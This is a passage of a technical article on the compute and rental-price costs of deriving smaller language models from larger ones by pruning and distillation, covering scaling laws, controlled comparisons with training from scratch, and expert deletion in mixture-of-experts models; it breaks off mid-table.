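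Running the teacher during distillation raises Minitron 8B's training compute per token by 63 per cent, so its 40-fold saving in tokens relative to Nemotron-3 8B is a 25-fold saving in compute. The saving falls to about 20-fold when the search over 15 candidate shapes is included, assuming that Muralidharan and colleagues distilled the candidates too. The search for the 4B model's shape covered 18 candidates.

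These omissions barely affect NVIDIA's family figure, which falls from 1.80 to about 1.76, because the parent's 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP is far larger than everything else. They matter much more to an outsider who starts with a free parent and needs compute only for the derivation. Making both derived models takes 7 × 10²¹ FLOP counting only the students, and about 1.7 × 10²² counting the teacher and the searches too.

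In their equal-compute test at the 4B size, Muralidharan and colleagues accounted for the teacher's compute by comparing 100 billion tokens of distillation with 150 billion of ordinary training. The formula gives about 220 billion instead of 150 billion. They may have matched running time rather than operations, since chips tend to run forward passes more efficiently than full training steps. The larger figure does not change the result for training from random weights, which scored only 26.2 on MMLU after 400 billion tokens, close to guessing, compared with 37.8 for the pruned and distilled model. It matters more for the comparison with ordinary retraining of the same pruned model, which scored 24.6 after 150 billion tokens and might have improved somewhat with another 70 billion.

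A developer could in principle run the teacher once, store its probabilities and reuse them for several students, but their size is an obstacle. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one full set of probabilities takes about 256 kilobytes at two bytes each, and 94 billion sets would fill 24 petabytes. Keeping only the 100 likeliest tokens at each position would reduce this to a manageable 60 terabytes or so, but Muralidharan and colleagues saw accuracy fall at that level of truncation. Training several students side by side from a single run of the teacher avoids the storage but requires enough chips to hold them all.

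Xia and colleagues used no teacher. They argue that for pretraining, distillation uses compute less efficiently than pruning followed by ordinary training, because running the teacher takes compute too. NVIDIA's results suggest that the better training signal from a teacher can be worth the extra compute, at least when the teacher is only two to four times the size of the student.

### GPU-hours and dollars

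Converting FLOP into money requires a price and a utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Xia and colleagues retrained the 2.7B model on 16 A100 chips, which together processed 77,000 tokens per second. That works out at 78 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 25 per cent of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. For NVIDIA's distillation of a 6B model from Qwen3-8B on H100s, utilisation works out at about 21 per cent.

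At Xia and colleagues' speeds, retraining took about 2,890 A100-hours. Learning the masks took another 59, which was 2 per cent of the chip time, though it used only 0.8 per cent of the tokens. Estimating the target losses for each kind of text took fewer than four A100-hours. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills 2026) lists an A100 at $1.38 an hour from the rental firm Massed Compute in October 2026. At that price, the whole run would cost about $4,100.

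H100s cost more per hour but less per operation. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its $2.74 figure from an index of actual deals in mid-October, and also reports a median advertised rate of $3.53. At $2.74 and 25 per cent utilisation, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $3,100. The newest chips are poor value for a small project. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about three and a half times the October price of an H100, for a little over twice the peak speed.

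The table below applies the same price and utilisation to several runs. Its second row covers the 4.5B model that Sreenivas and colleagues made from Llama 3.1 8B. It includes teacher correction, which trains the 8B parent on 100 billion tokens and takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distilling on 94 billion tokens takes another 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a third of which is for the teacher's forward passes. The student's own training takes less than 30 per cent of the combined compute.

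| Run | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, retraining only | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 910 | $2,500 |
| 4.5B model from Llama 3.1 8B, with teacher correction | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 9,900 | $27,000 |
| Minitron 8B, with teacher and search | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 11,000 | $30,000 |
| 3B model from scratch, 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 20,200 | $55,000 |
| 3B student with 24B teacher, 1 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²² | 74,000 | $203,000 |
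| 3B model from scratch, 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10²³ | 728,000 | $2.0 million |

These figures are rough. Doubling the utilisation would halve them, and paying the advertised rate would add 29 per cent. They still help put the percentage savings in perspective. Pruning the way Xia and colleagues did saves about $50,000 compared with training from scratch on a trillion tokens, which is a lot for a student but very little for a company. The saving reaches millions of dollars only in comparison with small models trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and a pruned model retrained on 50 billion tokens may well not match those.

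The fifth row shows that making a "pruned" model can be expensive. Distilling a 3B model from a 24B teacher for a trillion tokens costs nearly four times as much as training a 3B model from scratch on the same text, and over 80 per cent of what Meta's LLaMA2-7B would cost at the same rates. The run can still be good value if the model is much better, but it is well beyond a hobbyist's budget.

### A higher estimate for Minitron 4B

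An outside estimate for the model in the second row is much higher. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of model compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) added the 100 billion tokens of teacher correction to the 94 billion of distillation and assumed that about 256 H100s would process 0.3 to 1.0 million tokens per second. That gave a range of 2.3 to 7.5 days, from which they chose 120 hours for the version with narrowed layers and 140 hours for the version with fewer layers.

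Those times, 120 to 140 hours on 256 H100s, amount to 30,700 to 35,800 GPU-hours, or $84,000 to $98,000 at the same price. The FLOP calculation gives about 9,900 GPU-hours, or 39 hours on the same chips. Both estimates use the same number of tokens, but they differ more than threefold because they assume different speeds. In the longer estimate, each H100 would process 1,500 to 1,750 tokens per second and run at 7 or 8 per cent of its peak. Even the top of the assumed range, a million tokens per second across all 256 chips, implies only 18 per cent. In NVIDIA's Qwen3 run, each H100 processed about 4,100 tokens per second on a slightly heavier workload.

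The lower estimate therefore looks more accurate, although a less experienced team could easily end up near the higher one. The difference between 120 and 140 hours is also doubtful. von Rad and colleagues give the narrowed model a shorter time because its loss fell faster, but Sreenivas and colleagues trained both versions on 94 billion tokens. If anything, the version with fewer layers should have finished sooner, since it runs faster.

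The comparison with other compression methods holds on either estimate. Wanda, a sparse pruning method that needs no retraining, took 41 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. GPTQ, which quantizes weights to four bits, took ten minutes and reduced the model from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes, whereas the narrowed Minitron model takes up 8.5. Choosing and deleting parts costs almost nothing, and nearly all the cost of making a good derived model comes from retraining.

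Retraining produces a model that is faster than its parent as well as capable. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, which used long inputs and very short outputs, the narrowed model processed 68,600 tokens per second, against 41,500 for the parent and about the same for the parent after GPTQ. At those speeds, a developer who uses 9,900 H100-hours to make the derived model would have to process nearly four trillion tokens with it, in place of the parent, to recover those hours. A company with millions of customers might process that many, but a research group or a lone developer almost certainly would not, and would need some other reason to prune, such as a device that cannot hold the parent.

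### Costs outside the training run

Published savings normally cover only the run that produced the released model, leaving out the cost of the other experiments that are a normal part of research. Xia and colleagues trained their 2.7B model at full length at least twice, once for each of two ways of setting the target losses. While shrinking a 13B model to 7B, they also tried leaving code, scientific papers and StackExchange out of the pruning stage. They hoped the domains would then recover evenly, but the imbalance came back during retraining.

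Later teams spend less on trial and error because they can start from the ten recommendations that Muralidharan and colleagues drew from their experiments. But those recommendations may not be enough for a new parent model or a new body of text, as Sreenivas and colleagues found when they had to invent teacher correction. A team that budgeted for three full attempts at the 4.5B model would need about $80,000 for compute, instead of $27,000 for one.

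Training text can be free or very expensive. Xia and colleagues used a public dataset. Muralidharan and colleagues say their method removes the need to curate trillions of tokens. That is true for the derived models, but they drew their 94 billion training tokens from a collection that NVIDIA had already curated for the parent model. An outsider using a public dataset should not expect the same scores from the same number of tokens.

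For small projects, staff pay is probably the largest cost that the savings figures leave out. Renting the chips to retrain Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B would cost $4,100. Many engineers with the right skills earn more than that in two weeks, and anyone who has not set up such a run before would need longer than two weeks to do it. Pruning saves almost none of this work and may add some, because the team needs to understand the parent model's architecture as well as the usual training software.

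Finally, these runs produce base models, which continue text but do not reliably follow instructions. The work needed to turn one into an assistant varies widely. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 conversations and eight GPUs, while Mistral put its small models through several further stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose worked answers could run to 80,000 tokens. Mistral's quoted training figure of one to three trillion tokens does not include these stages.

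### Scaling laws with and without a free parent

Scaling laws are more general than the examples so far, which depend on particular models. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers can add pruning or distillation to the formula to estimate when each method is worth using, without training every possible model.

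Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, did this for sparse pruning, using 112 training runs of image classifiers and 48 of language models. Their law has the form:

loss = (*a*(1 − *S*)ᵇ + *c*) / *N*ᵈ + (*e*/*D*)ᶠ + *g*

Here *S* is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero, *N* is the number that survive, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. *S* appears only in the term for size, where it works like a multiplier on *N*. A model with three-quarters of its weights removed performs about as well as an unpruned one with 2.2 times as many weights as remain. With half removed, the multiplier is 1.6.

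Those runs pruned the models gradually during training. In a separate test, Frantar and colleagues took three image classifiers they had already trained on 16 billion images and pruned them using a further 5.6 per cent of that budget. They then used the law to work out how much data a model pruned throughout its training would need to reach the same loss.

The answer for the smallest classifier, at 50 per cent sparsity, was about 27 per cent of the original budget. If the trained model already exists, the choice is between 5.6 and 27, and pruning it is 4.9 times more efficient. If it does not, the choice is between 105.6 and 27, and pruning an existing model is about four times less efficient. The results for the other two classifiers were similar:

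| Share of weights removed | Advantage of pruning a trained model if it is free | If its training counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.4 to 4.9 times | 0.23 to 0.25 times |
| 75 per cent | 4.0 to 4.3 times | 0.21 to 0.23 times |
| 87.5 per cent | 2.5 to 2.7 times | 0.13 to 0.14 times |

The advantage shrinks at 87.5 per cent sparsity, probably because so heavily pruned a model differs greatly from the original. The Sheared LLaMA calculation shows the same reversal, at nearly the same size, but the similarity is partly luck. Frantar and colleagues compared two ways of producing a sparse image classifier, and predicted the cost of one without running it. We therefore can't assume that the factor of four applies to structured pruning of language models.

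Their work also shows that the best amount of pruning depends heavily on how compute is counted. If chips can skip zeroed weights during training, removing half of a language model's weights becomes the best choice before training reaches three times the most compute-efficient length. If chips cannot skip them, training has to last about 70 times the most compute-efficient length. Real hardware is usually closer to the second case.

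For distillation, the equivalent study is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Working mostly at Apple, they trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. In simplified form, they count compute as:

compute ≈ 6*SD* + 2*TD* + 6*TE*

The total compute for distillation has three terms. The first is training the student, which has *S* parameters, on *D* tokens. The second is the teacher's forward passes on those tokens, using its *T* parameters, and it drops out if the developer has already stored the teacher's outputs. The third is training the teacher on *E* tokens, which drops out if the teacher already exists. Including or leaving out each of the last two terms gives four possible totals.

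If the teacher's training isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training on a modest compute budget. As the budget grows, ordinary training catches up, though this takes a larger budget for larger students. Given enough data, ordinary training always matches or beats distillation. If the teacher's training is counted and it serves only one student, ordinary training wins at every budget Busbridge and colleagues considered. They say this should be expected, since otherwise training a second model first would be a better way to learn from text than learning from it directly. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if it will have several students, or if the company training it also plans to offer it to customers.

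They also found that a teacher's size affects the student only through how well the teacher predicts text. Better teachers help up to a point, after which the student gets worse, apparently because it can no longer imitate them. If a developer has to pay to train the teacher as well as run it, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, since a big one costs too much to run. Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA got a better 4B model with the 15B parent as teacher than with the pruned 8B model, although the larger teacher's forward passes took nearly twice as much compute. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because NVIDIA had already trained the 15B model.

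The students in this study started from random weights, which limits what the study can show about pruning. A pruned student should need less data, and ordinary training could overtake it at quite a different budget. The law also predicts only loss on English web text. Still, the finding about a teacher with a single student agrees with the arithmetic for Sheared LLaMA, which involved no distillation.

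*P² Law* (2024) uses the parent's size and loss, the pruning ratio and the number of retraining tokens to predict a pruned model's loss after retraining. The paper tried adapting two standard scaling laws, and the one from DeepMind's Chinchilla project fitted the results better than the one from OpenAI. Such a formula could help a developer decide when further retraining is no longer worth the money. It cannot determine whether pruning was a better choice than training a small model from scratch, because it assumes the developer already has the parent. That comparison requires training the scratch model as well. Xu and colleagues did this, and they too found that the better approach can change once the parent's training tokens are counted.

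## Controlled comparison: pruning against training from scratch

The cleanest way to measure what a derived model gains from its parent is to train the same small network twice on the same text, once from the pruned weights and once from random ones. Researchers ran this kind of test on image classifiers years ago, and pruning did poorly. In June 2026 Xu and colleagues published a similar test for language models.

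### Doubts from image networks

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested six structured pruning methods on standard image classifiers. For each pruned network, they also trained a network of the same shape from random weights, under two limits. The first allowed as many passes through the images as the large network had received, and the second allowed up to as much compute as the large network's training. The second limit allowed more passes because each pass takes less compute with a smaller network.

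With the larger budget, training from scratch did at least as well as pruning in most cases. A pruned and fine-tuned version of ResNet-34, an image classifier, got 72.6 per cent of test images right. The same small network trained from scratch got 72.8 per cent right with the smaller budget and 73.0 per cent with the larger. Liu and colleagues concluded that the inherited weights were of little use, and that structured pruning was mainly useful for finding a good shape for a small network.

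Sparse pruning did better against training from scratch. On ImageNet, the largest image collection in the study, removing 60 per cent of the weights in ResNet-50's convolutional layers and fine-tuning the rest gave 76.1 per cent accuracy, against 74.9 per cent for the better run from scratch. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that pruning can save training time when the large network has already been trained, as it has for anyone who downloads open weights.

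Other researchers disputed the result because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Liu and colleagues had mostly fine-tuned their pruned networks at the lowest rate used to train the large network. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) used better-chosen rates and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), Wang, Qin and colleagues found that the case against pruning mostly holds at a small learning rate and fails at a larger one.

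### The same text for every model

Liu and Sun later worked with Xu and colleagues on the version for language models. They trained their own parent model, using the design of Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. They then pruned it and retrained the result on another 50 billion tokens from the same collection.

Because they controlled all the data, they could give the scratch models the same text. One scratch run used only the 50 billion retraining tokens, and another used all 250 billion tokens that had gone into the parent and the pruned model. For every run, they tried five learning rates and kept the one that did best in a short trial. This addresses the main complaint about the image study.

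Three of the six pruning methods were Sheared LLaMA and the two versions of Minitron, one of which removes layers while the other narrows them. A fourth, FLAP, removes attention heads and feed-forward channels. It keeps those whose inputs vary most, taking into account the size of the weights that use those inputs. The other two, Wanda and SparseGPT, are sparse methods, which set individual weights to zero. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Xu and colleagues ran both in an unstructured form, where the zeros can fall anywhere, and in a 2:4 form, which keeps two of every four weights.

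The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and reading, on which guessing would score about 34. Each model has about 4.5 billion parameters, counting only non-zero weights in the sparse ones. The 8B parent scored 68.6.

| Method | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then retrained on 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
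| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned one scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher in every comparison, so the inherited weights were clearly useful. This doesn't contradict the image study, because Liu and colleagues never limited their from-scratch networks to so little training.

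With 250 billion tokens, training from scratch did about as well as pruning. According to Xu and colleagues, the comparison depends on granularity, meaning the size of the smallest piece that a method can remove. They say a long training run from scratch can match or beat structured pruning, but fine-grained sparse pruning keeps an advantage.

The scores fit that summary only loosely. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are structured methods, yet they scored 1.4 and 0.6 points higher than the longer scratch run, while the 2:4 version of SparseGPT scored slightly lower. Most of these differences are also small. The standard errors Xu and colleagues give for each benchmark imply an error of about 0.6 points on the difference between two averages, and they trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

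### Two awkward results for the summary

FLAP is a more serious exception than its 1.4-point lead suggests. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, its pruned model had a perplexity of 7.97, compared with 8.82 for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. No other pruned model in the main comparison did as well, including the sparse ones.

The average accuracy of FLAP's pruned model looks too low because of its OpenBookQA score. Xu and colleagues report the long Minitron-width scratch run in two places, with almost identical scores except on OpenBookQA, where it gets 42.6 in one and 31.0 in the other. They may have used two scoring rules, and FLAP's scores seem to come from the one that gives lower numbers. On the other seven benchmarks, FLAP's pruned model averages 72.0, the same as unstructured Wanda and a point above the best scratch models. Sheared LLaMA's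 small lead, however, disappears without OpenBookQA.

Minitron-width is puzzling for a different reason. Xu and colleagues retrained it on several amounts of text, and its perplexity was 8.0 after 30 billion tokens but 9.0 after 50 billion. The 30-billion version also scored higher on at least seven of the eight benchmarks. More training on similar text should not make a model that much worse, so something probably went wrong in the 50-billion run, perhaps in the choice of learning rate. The 30-billion version also had a lower perplexity than the model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, which had 8.7. If the 30-billion result is more typical, width pruning did not do worse than training from scratch.

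Removing layers is then the only method that clearly does worse than the longer training run from scratch. There is little evidence for a general rule about structured pruning.

### Removing more than half

Xu and colleagues also made deeper cuts with the two Minitron methods and compared the results with scratch models trained on the same 50 billion tokens:

| Nominal pruning ratio | Layers left by depth pruning | Advantage of depth pruning | Advantage of width pruning |
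|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 of 32 | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5 per cent | 8 of 32 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75 per cent | 4 of 32 | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3 per cent | 2 of 32 | −0.2 | +5.1 |

Only depth pruning loses its advantage over training from scratch near 81 per cent, though the paper reports this of pruning in general. Width pruning was still five points ahead at the same size, and its advantage in perplexity was larger at 81 per cent than at 50.

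The likely reason is that the layers of a transformer work in sequence. Each one learned to process the output of the layer before it, and two layers kept from a stack of 32 have lost nearly all the layers they were trained to work with. The two-layer model also inherits very little from the original layers, since about a billion of its 1.5 billion parameters are outside them. A width-pruned model of the same size keeps all 32 layers in a narrower form.

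Depth pruning gives the fastest models. At 81 per cent pruning, the two-layer model trained 11.2 times as fast as the 8B network, compared with 2.9 times for the narrow one. But a developer who wants the two-layer model gains little or nothing by pruning instead of starting from random weights.

An earlier experiment also found that inheriting weights helps less as more of the parent model is removed. Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025), in *Where to Begin*, cut smaller networks out of Pythia-6.9B and trained each on 10 billion tokens, as they did a network of the same shape that started with random weights. The inherited weights added 6.1 points of average accuracy at 2.9 billion parameters, 3.5 at one billion and 1.6 at 389 million, where 94 per cent of the parent was gone. Networks cut from the larger Pythia-12B benefited less at every size.

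The experiment's best-known figure is that the 2.9B model needed 9.2 times fewer tokens to match Pythia-2.8B. Both models had short training runs, so the figure describes an advantage early in training and does not show that pruning would save as much against a finished commercial model. Every model tested still scored about the same as guessing on MMLU, the exam benchmark.

### Sparse models keep their lead without much speed

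The unstructured models beat the longer scratch run by about a point, and their perplexity was slightly lower too. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because individual weights carry knowledge from the parent, and sparse pruning leaves most of the important ones in place. They also suggest that a network with fixed zeros is hard to train from random weights, since training can get stuck in a poor solution. To the extent that this second reason is true, the pruned models did better partly because the scratch models they were compared with were harder to train. That effect can't have been large, as the sparse scratch models scored 66.2 to 67.2 and the best dense one scored 67.5.

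For a developer, the more useful comparison is with the parent. The model pruned with unstructured Wanda scored 68.1, half a point less than its 8B parent. It also trained no faster in Xu and colleagues' tests, which used Google's TPU chips, because these have no hardware for skipping zeros. On the same chips, removing half the layers made training 1.9 times as fast, and narrowing the network made it 1.4 times as fast.

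Nvidia's graphics chips can speed up the 2:4 pattern but not scattered zeros. Lu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) that when half the weights are missing at random, a standard sparse format can need as much space for the positions of the remaining weights as for the weights themselves. More compact formats save memory, but the chip then has to spend time decoding them. Before that paper, no software for matrices of this kind had run faster than ordinary dense multiplication on these chips.

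Lu and colleagues got around the problem by sorting the weights. Most already fit the 2:4 pattern. The software moves the roughly 18 per cent that do not into empty slots elsewhere in the pattern and records how far each one moved. Slower units process the remaining weights, which make up less than 1 per cent. Their method is the first to beat dense multiplication on an H100, although the largest speedups they report, up to 1.64 times, are over other sparse software.

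CPUs handle scattered zeros more easily. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that LLaMA2-7B ran about four times as fast on a CPU with 90 per cent of its weights removed. But it is hard to keep such a model usable. Lu and colleagues report that, without retraining, using Wanda to remove half the weights of a 7B Llama model raised its perplexity from 5.5 to 7.8, and removing 70 per cent raised it to 215.

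### Matching tokens or matching compute

The 250-billion-token comparison gives both sides the same amount of text but not the same compute. Training the 8B parent and retraining the 4.5B derived model takes:

6 × 8.0 billion × 200 billion + 6 × 4.5 billion × 50 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

The scratch run takes 6 × 4.5 billion × 250 billion, or 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 38 per cent less than the pruning run. With the same compute as the pruning run, it could have continued to about 405 billion tokens. The image researchers' larger budget works in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' full calculation from 2023, which includes the compute for fine-tuning, gives the same number here.

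Xu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which lets us estimate the results at 405 billion. At that point, scratch models with the FLAP and Sheared LLaMA shapes would probably have scored about 66.4 and 66.5 on accuracy. FLAP's pruned model would then match its scratch counterpart, and Sheared LLaMA's would be slightly behind. FLAP's would still be ahead on WikiText-2, where even 500 billion tokens of training from scratch only lowered perplexity to 8.3. For sparse models, the correction hardly matters on chips that cannot skip zeros, because each token then takes as much compute as it does in the full 8B network.

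When the parent's training is counted, pruning to a dense model saves little or nothing, which is consistent with the scaling laws. The 50-billion comparison is the relevant one for a developer who gets the parent free.

Xu and colleagues did not test distillation, which NVIDIA relied on, and they acknowledge that it could narrow or close the gap for structured pruning. Krishnakumar and colleagues did test it, and it helped substantially when they counted only tokens. With ordinary training, their pruned one-billion-parameter model needed 2.1 times fewer tokens than Pythia-1B, and with distillation it needed 5.1 times fewer.

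But the teacher in that experiment was almost seven times the size of the student, and running it more than tripled the compute per token. The 5.1-fold saving in tokens was therefore only about a 1.6-fold saving in compute, less than pruning achieved without a teacher. At 389 million parameters, distillation would have needed about twice the compute of training the comparable Pythia model from scratch. These results come from very short runs with relatively large teachers, so they don't refute NVIDIA's results.

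### Starting from Meta's weights

An outsider would normally prune a model trained on far more than the 200 billion tokens that Xu and colleagues used for their parent. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of this size on more than 15 trillion tokens, and its released Llama-3.1-8B scores 74.0 on the eight benchmarks, against 68.6 for the parent. Xu and colleagues repeated the structured pruning experiments with Meta's model. These runs come closest to what an outsider would do, which is the case that matters for the spread of AI.

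The table shows how much higher the models pruned from Meta's weights scored than models of the same shape trained from scratch, after equal amounts of training on DCLM. Some of Xu and colleagues' averages do not match their benchmark scores, so the differences here are calculated from the individual scores.

| Training tokens for each model | Minitron, fewer layers | Minitron, narrower layers | FLAP | Sheared LLaMA |
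|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 12.1 | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| 30 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| 50 billion | 4.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 500 billion | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Pruning's advantage over training from scratch is very large at first and shrinks quickly, but it was still present at 500 billion tokens and was shrinking more slowly by then. Between 250 and 500 billion tokens, the advantage from removing layers fell from 2.0 to 1.9 points, and the advantage from narrowing them fell from 4.3 to 3.5.

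The narrowed model did about as well after 10 billion tokens as the scratch model did after 250 billion. At the rental prices used earlier, that compute costs about $800 instead of $21,000. After 50 billion tokens, the narrowed model was better than the scratch model trained on 500 billion. Removing layers saved far less. After 50 billion tokens, the model with layers removed still did worse than the scratch model trained on 250 billion.

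Sparse pruning gave a usable model without retraining. After SparseGPT removed half its weights, Meta's model averaged 67.5, about the same as the dense models trained from scratch on several hundred billion tokens. Narrowing Meta's model instead left it scoring 37.9, barely above guessing, until it was retrained.

Some of the pruned models' lead in these runs comes from Meta's private training text, which the scratch models were not trained on. But the quality of the parent seems to matter less than one might expect. Meta's model was 5.4 points better than the parent trained on 200 billion tokens. With depth pruning, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, the models pruned from it were only one to two points better than those pruned from the other parent after 500 billion tokens of retraining, so pruning seems to have removed much of what the extra training had added.

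The results also don't show how pruned models compare on harder work, because none of the eight benchmarks tests mathematics, programming or expert knowledge. A run of 500 billion tokens is short now that some small models train on 36 trillion, and nobody has repeated the controlled comparison at anything near that length.

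## Experiments on mixture-of-experts models: deleting experts without retraining

A dense model barely works after a large structured cut until its developer retrains it, usually on billions of tokens. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now MoE models, which can be pruned with much less compute. A developer can delete half the experts from some of these models, without retraining, and the model will still write code about as well as before.

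### What happens when an expert is missing

Experts make up nearly all of a large MoE model. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*). Each token uses only eight of the 256 experts in a layer, but all 256 take up memory. Deleting half the experts would shrink the model from about 240 gigabytes to 125.

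For a token *x*, the layer's output is:

*h*(*x*) = Σ *g*ₖ(*x*) × *f*ₖ(*x*)

The sum runs over the experts that the router selects for that token. Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the list of numbers that expert *k* produces, and *g*ₖ(*x*) is its router weight, which sets how much that output counts. In most of these models the selected experts' weights add up to one.

A developer deletes an expert by removing its parameters from the file, along with the row of the router that scores it. The router still picks eight experts, but from a smaller pool, so a token that would have used the deleted expert gets the next-best one instead. The damage can be so mild because the deletion directly affects only those tokens, and replaces just one of the eight contributions to each. Narrowing a dense model changes the computation for every token.

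### The REAP score

The developer still has to choose which experts to delete. The best-known method comes from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, who worked at the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary. They run calibration data through the model once and give each expert *j* a score:

*S*ⱼ = average of *g*ⱼ(*x*) × ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖ over the tokens that use expert *j*

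The double bars mean the length of the output vector, so an expert scores low if the router gives it little weight or if its output is small. The developer then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer.

The score comes from an estimate of the error caused by deleting an expert. If expert *i* replaces expert *j*, the main error is at most *g*ⱼ × (‖*f*ⱼ‖ + ‖*f*ᵢ‖). The replacement varies from token to token, so it can't be known in advance, but deleting an expert with a small *g*ⱼ‖*f*ⱼ‖ keeps the known part of the error low.

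REAP averages an expert's contribution only over the tokens that use it, which protects experts that the router seldom picks but that contribute a lot when it does. An older method, which deletes the least-used experts, can fail almost completely. When Lasby and colleagues used it to remove half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, the average code-generation score fell from 63.6 to 1.0, compared with 61.9 when they used REAP.

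They tested REAP on models with about 20 billion to a trillion parameters. The table shows the two largest before and after losing half their experts. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Coder-480B, full | Half the experts | Kimi-K2, full | Half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
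| Using software tools | 69.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

Both models lost less than two points on code generation, which Lasby and colleagues call "near-lossless", but some other losses in the table were too large to fit that description. Kimi-K2 lost ten points on tool use even though the calibration data included examples of it, and its score on multi-turn tool-use tasks fell from 35.5 to 16.4. The smaller models also lost more on code, about 7 per cent on average.

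The results of pruning depend heavily on the calibration data. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, several of the pruned models could no longer write coherent programs and scored zero.

### Why deleting beats merging

Earlier studies found that merging similar experts worked better than deleting them. Those studies mostly used multiple-choice tests, in which a model only has to rank a few given answers.

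Lasby and colleagues argue that merging has a built-in flaw. Suppose a developer merges experts *i* and *j*. In the original model, the router mixes their outputs in a proportion *r*(*x*) = *g*ᵢ/(*g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ) that changes with each token. The merged expert has to use one fixed proportion, α, for all of them. The resulting error is:

error = average of (*g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ)² × (*r* − α)² × ‖*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ‖²

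This is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts do the same thing. Deleting one of them leaves the router free to weight each remaining expert separately. The derivation assumes that merging averages the experts' outputs, whereas real methods average their parameters, but the experiments agree with it. Halving the number of experts in the smaller models lowered multiple-choice scores by about 13 per cent with both REAP and the better of two merging methods. On code, both merging methods lowered scores by more than 20 per cent. Writing a program takes hundreds of tokens, and the merged models' predictions drifted further from the original model's as the answer got longer.

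A newer merging method, REAM, avoids adding the router weights together, so the argument doesn't fully apply to it. Its developers report that it slightly outperforms REAP. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compared the two methods on five tasks from their employer, the web-hosting company Hostinger, using two models of about 30 billion parameters. REAP did significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. With a quarter of the Qwen model's experts removed, REAP kept 93.6 per cent of the model's quality on writing tasks and REAM kept 62.5 per cent. The two methods keep nearly the same experts, so REAM's larger loss seems to come from blending the other experts into them. Rasymas and Kvedaras had to write their own version of REAM, which leaves some doubt, but small differences in code probably don't explain so wide a gap.

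### A coding model from half the experts

In July 2026 an independent researcher tried the same thing on a model that many more people could run. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token. Jha used REAP to delete different shares of the experts, with 3.15 million tokens of calibration data, roughly 70 per cent of it related to coding. Jha then tested the pruned models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems.

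| Experts kept | Parameters | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75 per cent | 27.0 billion | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
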